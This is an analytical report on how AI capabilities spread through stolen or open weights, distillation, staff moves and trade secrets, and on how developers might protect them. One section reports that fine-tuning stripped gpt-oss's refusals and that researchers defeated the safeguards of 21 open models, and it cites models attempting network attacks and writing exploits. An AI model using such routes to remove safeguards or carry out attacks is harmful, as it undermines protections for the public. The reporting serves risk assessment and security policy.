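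Cursor has built on Kimi's weights, but it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Its work on Kimi may still help, since Cursor can apply the tasks, training software and experience it gained to the new model. A thief with enough chips could likewise work with stolen weights first and apply what it learned to training its own model.

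### Inkling's use of Kimi as a teacher

Thinking Machines pretrained its own 975-billion-parameter model, Inkling, on 45 trillion tokens, so it took much less from Moonshot than Cursor did. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final training phase. More precisely, it used such data for a first round of SFT at the start of post-training. The company says this round used a small fraction of the compute, and that large-scale RL, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, accounted for most of the rest.

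Inkling's scores are close to Kimi K2.5's in science (87.2% versus 87.9% on GPQA Diamond) and higher in terminal work (63.8% versus 51.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1). Thinking Machines has not published a version trained without the Kimi data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the data helped. The company's choice to use it supports Nathan Lambert's view that distilled examples mainly give a model a start before RL. It also shows how easily a developer can get that start from a free model, without secretly collecting answers from Claude.

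Inkling's refusals differed from those of its teacher, Kimi K2.5. On FORTRESS, a test of harmful requests about subjects such as weapons, Inkling scored 78.0% and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1%. Thinking Machines had trained Inkling to its own specification of safe behaviour, which evidently influenced its refusals more than its teacher's data did.

### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

Stolen weights stop being an advantage once rivals can download an equally capable model. Suppose a developer had stolen GPT-5.5 when OpenAI released it in April 2026 and had never trained it further. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with a range of models when Ergo launched, and the results show how the stolen model would have compared with others in December.

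| Test | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 83.3 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 69.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private programming test) | 55.3 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13.1 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test of very long tasks) | 7.3 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

By then the thief could have downloaded a better model for each of these tests, so the theft would have gained it less than eight months. That is consistent with the average lag of four months that Epoch AI measures for open-weight models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and scored 95.5 on the scale SemiAnalysis uses. The open-weight DeepSeek V3 came close about seven months later, in December, with a score of 94.1.

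The age of the weights matters far more on some tests than on others. GPT-5.5 remains close to the best models at ordinary professional work but cannot do most of the very long tasks. Benchmark designers also pick tasks that older models fail, so new tests exaggerate how far those models have fallen behind. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A developer that holds older weights and only wants to automate a fixed task does not need to keep up with newer models.

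A capable thief would also keep training the model. Composer 2.5, which was trained further from Kimi K2.5, scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That is about 19 points more than Moonshot reports for the original model and level with Claude Opus 4.7, but well behind GPT-5.5 at 82.7%. Extra training can therefore keep weights useful for longer, at least in the area the developer chooses.

Stolen weights may lose their commercial value within a few months but could remain dangerous for years. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model appears. The difference it makes shrinks only if defences improve or equally good help becomes available elsewhere.

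### Worst-case tests of open models

Before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own methods to train gpt-oss-120b further in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, one of the company's best closed models at the time.

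In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1. The hacking training did not clearly improve performance, and every version scored below o3.

OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk in biology is meaningful help for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model stayed below the "High" threshold in both fields. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other open-weight models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstates how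 much gpt-oss added to the danger.

Leaving out some biology training data offered little visible protection. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets when training its open-weight model, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount.

The reassuring result on hacking is now out of date. The researchers attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and newer open models are much better at long tasks. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but the attack would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. By October, Epoch AI had found that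 GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Other developers have also tested open models for dangerous abilities. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged that releasing its coding model was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological or chemical catastrophe. Thinking Machines' staff and outside testers examined Inkling, but the company was still studying how fine-tuning affected the model's safety when it released the weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends studying this before release. That seems right, because a developer can fix a closed service after launch but cannot fix copies on other people's computers.

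### Losing the safeguards

OpenAI's experiment also showed that a model's refusals offer little protection once somebody can change its weights. After further training, gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. Other open-weight models seem to have the same weakness. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale for harm'* (August 2026) reported that researchers had defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

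High scores on refusal tests are therefore useful for judging how a model will respond to ordinary users, but they are poor evidence that it will resist determined attackers. Sometimes an attacker doesn't even have to alter the model. Kimi K3 attempted the offensive tasks that the two government institutes set, despite its safeguards.

Theft of a closed model would be worse in one respect, because the thief could run it without the separate systems that check requests and answers. The institutes disabled such systems when they measured the hacking skills of leading American models, so their results are a fair guide to the capability a thief would get, which is less restricted than what the public can use.

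### The case for and against open release

Companies want open weights to avoid depending on another company's service. Amazon's customers told it they wanted control over their AI, including the option to run it on their own hardware and train it on their own data. Cursor was also competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while relying on their models, as The Decoder points out. Building on Kimi let it sell an alternative at $2.50 per million output tokens. According to Interconnects, open models greatly reduce costs once they can do a given task.

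Open weights also help people study AI. Many of the experiments on distillation and safeguards required models that academics could retrain and inspect. Outside researchers can also find faults that a developer missed or chose not to disclose.

The strongest objection to releasing weights is that nobody can undo it. A provider that keeps its weights private can ban an abusive customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model, but a publisher can do none of these once people have copied the file. The publisher also gives every rival the result of its pretraining, which may be why some of the most capable models remain closed.

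Both sides partly agree on the facts but disagree about what to compare a release with. OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss mainly by its low marginal risk, the danger it added beyond that of models people could already download. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding a second one does little good. But every developer can make the same argument about its latest release, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases that each add little risk could still make open models dangerous. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

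The delay between closed and open models offers a possible compromise. If developers of closed models find a dangerous ability first, governments and companies have some months to prepare before it becomes freely available. They can repair software in that time, but probably not rebuild a country's defences against pandemics. The case for openness is strong for models whose worst-case versions add little to existing dangers. It is much weaker for a model that would be the first to give novices serious help with a biological weapon, because even a short delay could be valuable and the release could not be undone.

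## Staff movement, trade-secret cases and tacit knowledge

Cursor could do a lot with Kimi's weights because its engineers already knew how to run large-scale RL. A developer can't download that skill but can hire people who have it, and those people may also bring secrets. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a researcher can remember an algorithmic secret and pass it on in a sentence or two. The new employer then keeps the secret even if the researcher leaves. Tacit knowledge takes longer to pass on, and the employer may lose it if the person leaves before colleagues have learned it.

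### Lasers that would not work

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the best-known study of tacit knowledge, traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure, an electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly, so the laser uses pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, announced it early in 1970 and published an article that June.

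Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and somebody who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or hired somebody from one. Four of the twelve knowledge transfers Collins mapped involved a long-term move of staff.

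Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives one reason for the failures. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, and people working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was so long that it had too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw the capacitor mounted on a frame close to the electrode and copied the arrangement, whether or not they knew why it mattered.

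Visits often failed too, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. Another group found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had made a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

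Some of the missing knowledge was withheld rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always proved it had built the laser but never explained enough for others to build one. Some laboratories also showed visitors only part of their equipment. An employee who changes jobs can tell the new employer whatever the old one withheld. But if nobody has noticed that a short wire matters, the new employer benefits only if the employee builds the device the same way as before.

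A later, much more detailed article gave scale drawings and part numbers. An American group that planned to follow it still telephoned its authors first, and changed the electrode material after the call. One British laboratory that had failed to build a laser bought a finished one. It then had a working device but not the skill to make another, much like a developer that obtains a model's weights.

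Sometimes the delay is far longer than it was with the laser. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, which Western scientists failed to repeat for about twenty years. Collins attributes the delay only partly to missing tacit knowledge.

### Designing and building the bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. Their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, includes knowledge that perhaps nobody could put into words.

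According to an article in The Independent, the Manhattan Project's physicists expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, and a later programme would have to rediscover much of what they knew.

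The size of Los Alamos is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it shows that engineering a bomb took a great deal of work, but not that the results were impossible to write down. The Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, is an apparent counterexample. An American weapons laboratory gave young physicists with no weapons experience access only to unclassified information, and they produced a design. Nobody built it, so the experiment did not test the engineering skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

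Even a country with all the relevant skills needs other resources to build a nuclear weapon. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. When a weapons programme lacks several of these, its failure is weak evidence about the importance of tacit knowledge. The same problem affects comparisons between AI developers, because those with less experience usually also have fewer chips.

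### The equivalent skills in AI

Training a large model requires similar judgement. When a run becomes unstable, an engineer has to decide whether the cause is the data, numerical errors, a faulty chip or a bad setting, while thousands of expensive chips do no useful work. Written records such as the logbook Meta published for its OPT-175B run help, but an engineer cannot always diagnose a new run from a list of past failures.

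Another skill is judging which results from small experiments will hold at full scale. The Chinchilla rule shows how badly small runs can mislead. Researchers learn this judgment partly through expensive mistakes. By Rethink Priorities' estimates, OpenAI spent about $37 million on compute for GPT-3 beyond the final training run, including experiments and failed attempts. A researcher who took part can tell a new employer which ideas to skip, which saves it some of that expense.

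Running a large cluster also takes practice. Meta's "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. An experienced team writes software that detects failures and restarts the run with little lost work. A developer without that software wastes part of its compute, even if its recipe is good.

Unlike a laser, software can be copied exactly. If a developer obtained another's training code, it would get every setting, including those whose importance nobody had noticed. The λ setting that nearly ruined PPO in DeepSeek's tests was as easy to overlook as the position of a capacitor, but anyone who copied the code would have copied the right value with it. Leaked code therefore probably transfers more skill than a circuit diagram did. It transfers less when the rival uses different chips or a much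 larger model, because the old settings may no longer work.

Experienced rivals can also manage without much tacit knowledge from the inventor. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. The academics already had related skills, as DeepMind did when it overtook GPT-3. Lacking tacit knowledge is probably a greater obstacle for newcomers than for a leader's closest rivals.

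### What happened when people moved

Several developers got their start from people who had left another developer. The table shows how long each took to release a competitive model, counting from its founding or, for Meta, from its hiring campaign. "Competitive" is used loosely here, since Mistral Large and Inkling were further from the frontier at release than Claude 3 Opus was.

| Developer | Where the people came from | Competitive model | Time | Resources |
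|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | About 3 years | About $700 million raised by spring 2022, billions later |
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months | Nearly €500 million raised in 2023 |
| xAI | DeepMind, OpenAI and others | Grok 3, February 2025 | About 2 years | A cluster of about 100,000 GPUs |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI and others | Inkling, 2026 | At least a year | $2 billion in its first funding round |
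| Meta's superintelligence lab | OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and others | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months | About $72 billion of company-wide capital spending in 2025 |

Anthropic is the best of these cases for studying tacit knowledge. Its founders included Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling rule. OpenAI had already published both, so the founders' main advantage in building a similar model was experience. By December 2021, within a year of its founding, Anthropic had published experiments on a 52-billion-parameter model. Meta, a far larger company, took until May 2022 to replicate GPT-3.

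But investors gave Anthropic large sums because they trusted its founders, so the company gained skill and compute at the same time. The same is true of every start-up in the table. DeepMind had also built a stronger model than GPT-3 by the end of 2020 without hiring GPT-3's developers. OpenAI's former staff evidently helped Anthropic start quickly, but a developer with its own experts and chips did not need them.

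Meta's case makes it a little easier to separate the effect of skill from that of money, because Meta was rich and had plenty of chips before it began hiring. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025, it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory, and recruited researchers from its main rivals. In early April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the outcome uncertain. Meta released Muse Spark that month and reported that its new pretraining recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

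That comparison covers about a year. If better methods across the field make compute three times as effective each year, general progress explains a factor of three and leaves a factor of slightly more than three unexplained. If the yearly gain is tenfold, general progress explains nearly all of the improvement. Meta had also fallen behind, so it could catch up partly by adopting published methods. The new staff may well have caused much of the improvement, but nobody knows how well Meta's existing researchers would have done with the same budget and the chance to start over.

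### Moves between the United States and China

Staff move in both directions, but the developers with the most compute pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for China's lower cost of living, American pay is still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

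Some researchers do go to Chinese developers. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked with researchers at Google and Meta before he co-founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot released Kimi K2 28 months later, in July 2025. Wu Yonghui left Google after about 17 years and joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research on its models. ByteDance already had a large research team and one of China's biggest computing budgets, so its later models cannot show how much he contributed.

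DeepSeek shows that a developer can reach a high level mostly with people trained in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, many of them for only a year.

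These figures make it unlikely that DeepSeek depended on a steady supply of staff from American companies. They don't rule out a large contribution from a few people, since one researcher who had seen a leading developer's experiments could save a team months of work. A list of employers also doesn't show what DeepSeek learned from papers, conversations or other developers' models. Still, a policy that only stopped people moving from the United States to China would have left DeepSeek with most of its staff.

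### What the court cases show

Court cases give more detail about what departing employees take, but less about whether it helps a rival. The clearest example is *United States v. Linwei Ding*. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The documents described Google's AI chips, its computers built around GPUs, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

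During the same period, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese technology company, then founded his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Prosecutors had to prove that Ding took secrets and intended to benefit himself or China, not that anyone succeeded in using them, so the conviction does not show that a Chinese developer trained a better model with Google's technology. His plans would also have been hard to carry out. The documents explained how Google ran its clusters, but a start-up would still have needed thousands of chips, as well as engineers who could adapt software written for Google's own hardware. Collins' study suggests that Ding's experience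 would have helped with adapting the software, but he was only one engineer and many teams had built the system.

Elon Musk's company xAI has filed lawsuits that relate more directly to model development. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited several xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI built its data centres so quickly. OpenAI denied wanting other companies' trade secrets.

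In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but not how OpenAI had obtained or used the secrets. The ruling concerned only what xAI had alleged, so it leaves open whether anything useful reached OpenAI. Such cases seldom measure a gain in capability because the evidence would be in the rival's code and experiments, which the accuser rarely sees before a lawsuit is well advanced.

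An employee can also pass on a secret without copying a file. If a researcher tells new colleagues that an approach failed, they can avoid it without leaving any record. Court cases therefore overrepresent people who took documents and probably miss the easiest form of transfer.

### Agents in place of experienced staff

A developer that cannot hire experienced engineers might use AI agents instead. The Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* argues that machines cannot reach knowledge that exists only in people's memories. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent could learn such knowledge by reading. But an agent can also run experiments, and it may independently find a fix that experienced engineers already know, as the K2 Team did when it stopped entropy collapse.

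The best public evidence on whether AI agents can replace tacit knowledge is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), in which staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held regular sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Experienced colleagues often pass on tacit knowledge through this kind of help, so the declines suggest that agents can already replace some of it.

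In November OpenAI reported that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Across all kinds of work, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

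The 79% is encouraging for a developer short of experienced staff, but noticing that a run has gone wrong is often easier than fixing it. The 25% may understate what agents can do, since a developer can test serving code and try again. If attempts were independent and testing always identified code that worked, at least one of four attempts would succeed 68% of the time. But an agent that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again, so the true figure is lower.

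OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the improvement could come from people learning what to delegate. A less experienced developer might lack that skill. Agents also still needed supervision on longer work. In the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Agents have made less progress in deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output at OpenAI. In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing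 to have better ideas than agents.

Anthropic reports a similar shift. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the company's research AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The figure is less reliable than an independent measurement because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it.

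METR, an outside evaluation group, examined whether this work had sped up Anthropic's progress. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had no comparison group. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks a description of how it works could help rivals.

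### Whether agents help followers catch up

Trailing developers already use leading models for skilled work. According to Anthropic's records, Alibaba has used Claude to help develop RL environments, and SenseTime has used it to start and monitor training runs. A developer with no expert on unstable training runs can now ask a model trained on most of what experts have published. This probably helps weak developers more, because strong ones already employ people who know the answers.

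Leading developers also have advantages. Their agents work with internal code and the results of past experiments, which a customer's agent cannot access. They can also use their models before releasing them. Epoch AI points out that a developer with more compute can run more agents, so automation might widen the gap even if every developer had equally good models.

In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, three to six times the salary of a junior researcher at DeepSeek. A follower could pay much less by running an open-weight model on its own chips, but it couldn't then use those chips for training. For some time, a developer short of compute may still do better to hire another engineer.

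Agents may also make skill easier to steal. An engineer who repairs a failing run from experience may never record or explain their reasoning, but an agent doing the same work can leave a log of what it checked, which ideas failed and what worked. Thousands of such logs would record much of the practical knowledge that a rival once had to hire people to get, and a thief could copy them as easily as any other file.

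## Expert assessments of what can be protected

Protecting a channel can be a poor use of money even if the channel transfers a lot of capability. A developer can restrict access to a file much more easily than it can contain an idea that hundreds of its employees have heard. Security experts have therefore tried to work out which kinds of know-how a developer could realistically protect, against whom, and at what cost.

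### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and sets a security level to match each. In RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same attackers and work out what protecting insights would require at each level. The table shows the resources they assume and some of the measures they add at each level.

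| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some added measures for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Monitoring of key computers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff |
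| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, encryption between compartments, strict travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists with state support, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work on insights, no staff who work across the top compartments |

The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and RAND thinks many developers probably meet them already. Staff start to notice the restrictions at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works and might be impossible without government help. Secure buildings, vetting programmes and checks on suppliers can take years to set up, so RAND advises companies that may need them to start planning now.

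*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) notes that Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2". Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, but it is not meant to stop a disgruntled employee or an intelligence service. Google may have improved its security since then, but its statement shows how far a leading developer was from the higher levels in 2025.

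### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

Weights are files, so a developer can decide where to keep them. RAND's first study lists the five settings in which they need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and installation on customers' own servers. Even level 2 security for weights requires the developer to keep them on servers and off laptops. This disrupts work relatively little because most employees can use a model without access to the file.

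Researchers need insights to do their jobs, so insights end up on laptops, in messages and in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights completely is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. They recommend dividing insights into compartments so that no single employee knows everything. They also require a developer to protect its weights before adding protection for insights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

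The second study lists 44 routes by which a developer could lose insights. It takes 38 from the study of weights and adds six, mainly because people can communicate insights in ways that don't work for a file of weights.

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which attackers could use each route and how well each security level would stop them. The researchers compared the judgements about attackers with those about security levels to find levels that looked too weak or too strict, then adjusted the measures.

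The experts agreed on most of the basic measures at levels 1 and 2, the need for compartmentalization, and the importance of staff. They worried most about threats that involve people, including employees who unintentionally say too much. They rated several attack routes as feasible even for amateurs, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The experts disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproofed and shielded rooms. Most of those with an intelligence background considered it essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money. They also disagreed about security measures that slow research. Supporters generally accepted that the slowdown is a significant drawback, and opponents generally accepted that the measures improve security, but they disagreed about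 whether a company's insights are valuable enough to justify them.

The experts in RAND's study judged whether theft was feasible, and the researchers deliberately did not estimate what a rival would gain. Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was well qualified to judge whether a defence would hold, but less qualified to judge how much a stolen training method would improve another developer's model. A secret that all 20 agreed was easy to steal could still be obsolete in a month. Estimates of the gain have to come from other evidence, such as replications and distillation experiments.

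### Three views on what to protect first

Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting the file containing Claude's weights. He worried mainly that a criminal, terrorist or state could misuse the model, and less about the loss of valuable property. RAND's first study adds that weights combine the results of the compute, data and methods that went into them.

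William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told the same publication that it was "too late", because capable weights were already free to download and people knew how to train more. Clinton agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the risks that worried him most. His argument concerns frontier models, which open models match only after a delay.

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI developers needed strong protection for their methods years before they would need it for the weights of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He reasoned that stealing GPT-4's weights would have done little for China, but that developers were already working on the methods that would lead to AGI. He thought those methods could help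 a rival as much as 10 to 100 times more compute.

He also thought developers could keep such secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of a breakthrough, even if more need the general idea. He compared AI developers to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

Aschenbrenner thought work on protecting weights should not be delayed, because the infrastructure takes years to build. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, since a rival could use it to catch up even from far behind. Agents now do a substantial part of OpenAI's research work, so by his reasoning, protecting weights is more urgent than it was in 2024.

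Miles Brundage, who previously worked on policy research at OpenAI, argued in early 2025 for concentrating on protecting the weights of the most capable models. He expected that protecting a large fraction of algorithmic secrets would be too costly, though he thought some were worth protecting for a time. Weights are large, few people need direct access to them, and a data centre can limit outgoing data. He compared them with the private keys that secure internet traffic, which companies routinely keep safe while billions of people rely on them.

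He also replied to the objection that rivals can distil a model instead of stealing it. He argued that distillation may fall short when the quality of the base model matters a great deal, in which case an attacker will still want the weights. Models distilled from R1 scored below it even in the subjects they were trained on, which supports his argument.

### Rediscovery, compute and the cost of secrecy

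Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Brundage comes down to how long a method stays secret. Aschenbrenner's estimate assumes that better methods improve compute efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. A lead in methods of *T* years is then worth a compute factor of:

10^(0.5 × *T*)

A factor of 10 requires a two-year lead, and a factor of 100 requires four years. If rivals would rediscover the methods within six months, secrecy provides a factor of only 1.8. Rethink Priorities also estimates six months for the discoveries behind GPT-3.

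Some methods may be worth much more than the average trend suggests, and Aschenbrenner had such breakthroughs in mind. OpenAI's o1, which came out a few months after his essay, was the first big test of his view. DeepSeek matched its reasoning in only four months, partly with methods it already had, so better security at OpenAI might not have delayed it for long. But if American methods leaked to Chinese developers, the weak security that Aschenbrenner complained about would partly explain the short lags.

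The two also disagree about how much protection compute offers. Brundage relies on it because methods are useful only to someone with chips, and governments can control chips more easily than ideas. Aschenbrenner thought China might eventually build larger data centres than the United States, so a shortage of chips would not keep China from using American secrets for long. For now, the United States has a large lead in high-end compute, which supports Brundage's view.

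The downside of secrecy also depends on how much it slows research. Aschenbrenner considers a 10% slowdown acceptable, because progress at 90% of full speed is better than a lead that rivals steal immediately. A developer at 90% speed loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so security that slows it this much increases its lead only if it sets rivals back by more than that, which seems possible. Brundage uses a 50% slowdown as an example of what no company could bear. A developer would then lose six months of progress a year, more than the average lag that Epoch AI measures for open-weight models.

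Neither percentage is a measurement, and the real cost probably varies widely between measures. A company also has to worry about domestic competitors that accept less security and move faster. Aschenbrenner proposes that all American developers accept the same restrictions, while Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better security tools. Delaney and Acharya also doubt that competition alone will produce enough security, because improvements to widely used software help every company, including those that did not pay for them.

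Secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to find dangers. Delaney and Acharya warn that neither the public nor independent auditors can see the risks of models that companies use only internally. RAND's level 4 would add reviews of what employees publish, which could delay the publication of safety research as well as trade secrets. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's assessment is an example of the conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny. Protecting weights interferes less with that scrutiny, because outsiders can test a model thoroughly without being able to copy it.

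### Protecting weights, methods and data

The table compares the main protections. The effects it lists are judgements based on the evidence so far, since nobody has tested most of these measures against a capable rival.

| Protection | Channel | Likely effect | Main cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | Weights | Large if it holds, but no protection against distillation | Years of work on hardware and data centres |
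| Compartments | Recipes, architecture, data methods | Delays the spread of details more than of general ideas | Slower research |
| Staff vetting | Recipes, tacit knowledge | Reduces deliberate theft but not careless talk | May exclude foreign researchers |
| Non-compete terms | Recipes, tacit knowledge | Makes a leaver's knowledge older before a rival can use it | Restricts workers and new companies |
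| Exclusive data contracts | Training data | Keeps particular tasks from rivals, but not the supplier's experience | Four to five times the ordinary price |
| Hiding reasoning traces | Outputs | Makes distillation less effective | Customers can check less of the reasoning |
| Customer checks | Outputs | Large if all good teacher models have them | Lost revenue, mistakes about honest customers |
| Limiting release | Outputs | Strong until wider release | Fewer people benefit from or test the model |

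To protect weights, Brundage suggests requiring several people to approve any transfer out of a data centre. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let only certain kinds of data through, and well-funded outside testers would repeatedly try to defeat the system. Another important component is confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, but when he wrote, it did not yet work for models of commercial size.

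A developer doesn't have to protect everything equally. RAND gives the example of a company that aims to protect its weights at security level 4 and its insights at level 2. That would put most of the inconvenience on the few people who handle the weights and leave most researchers free to talk to one another.

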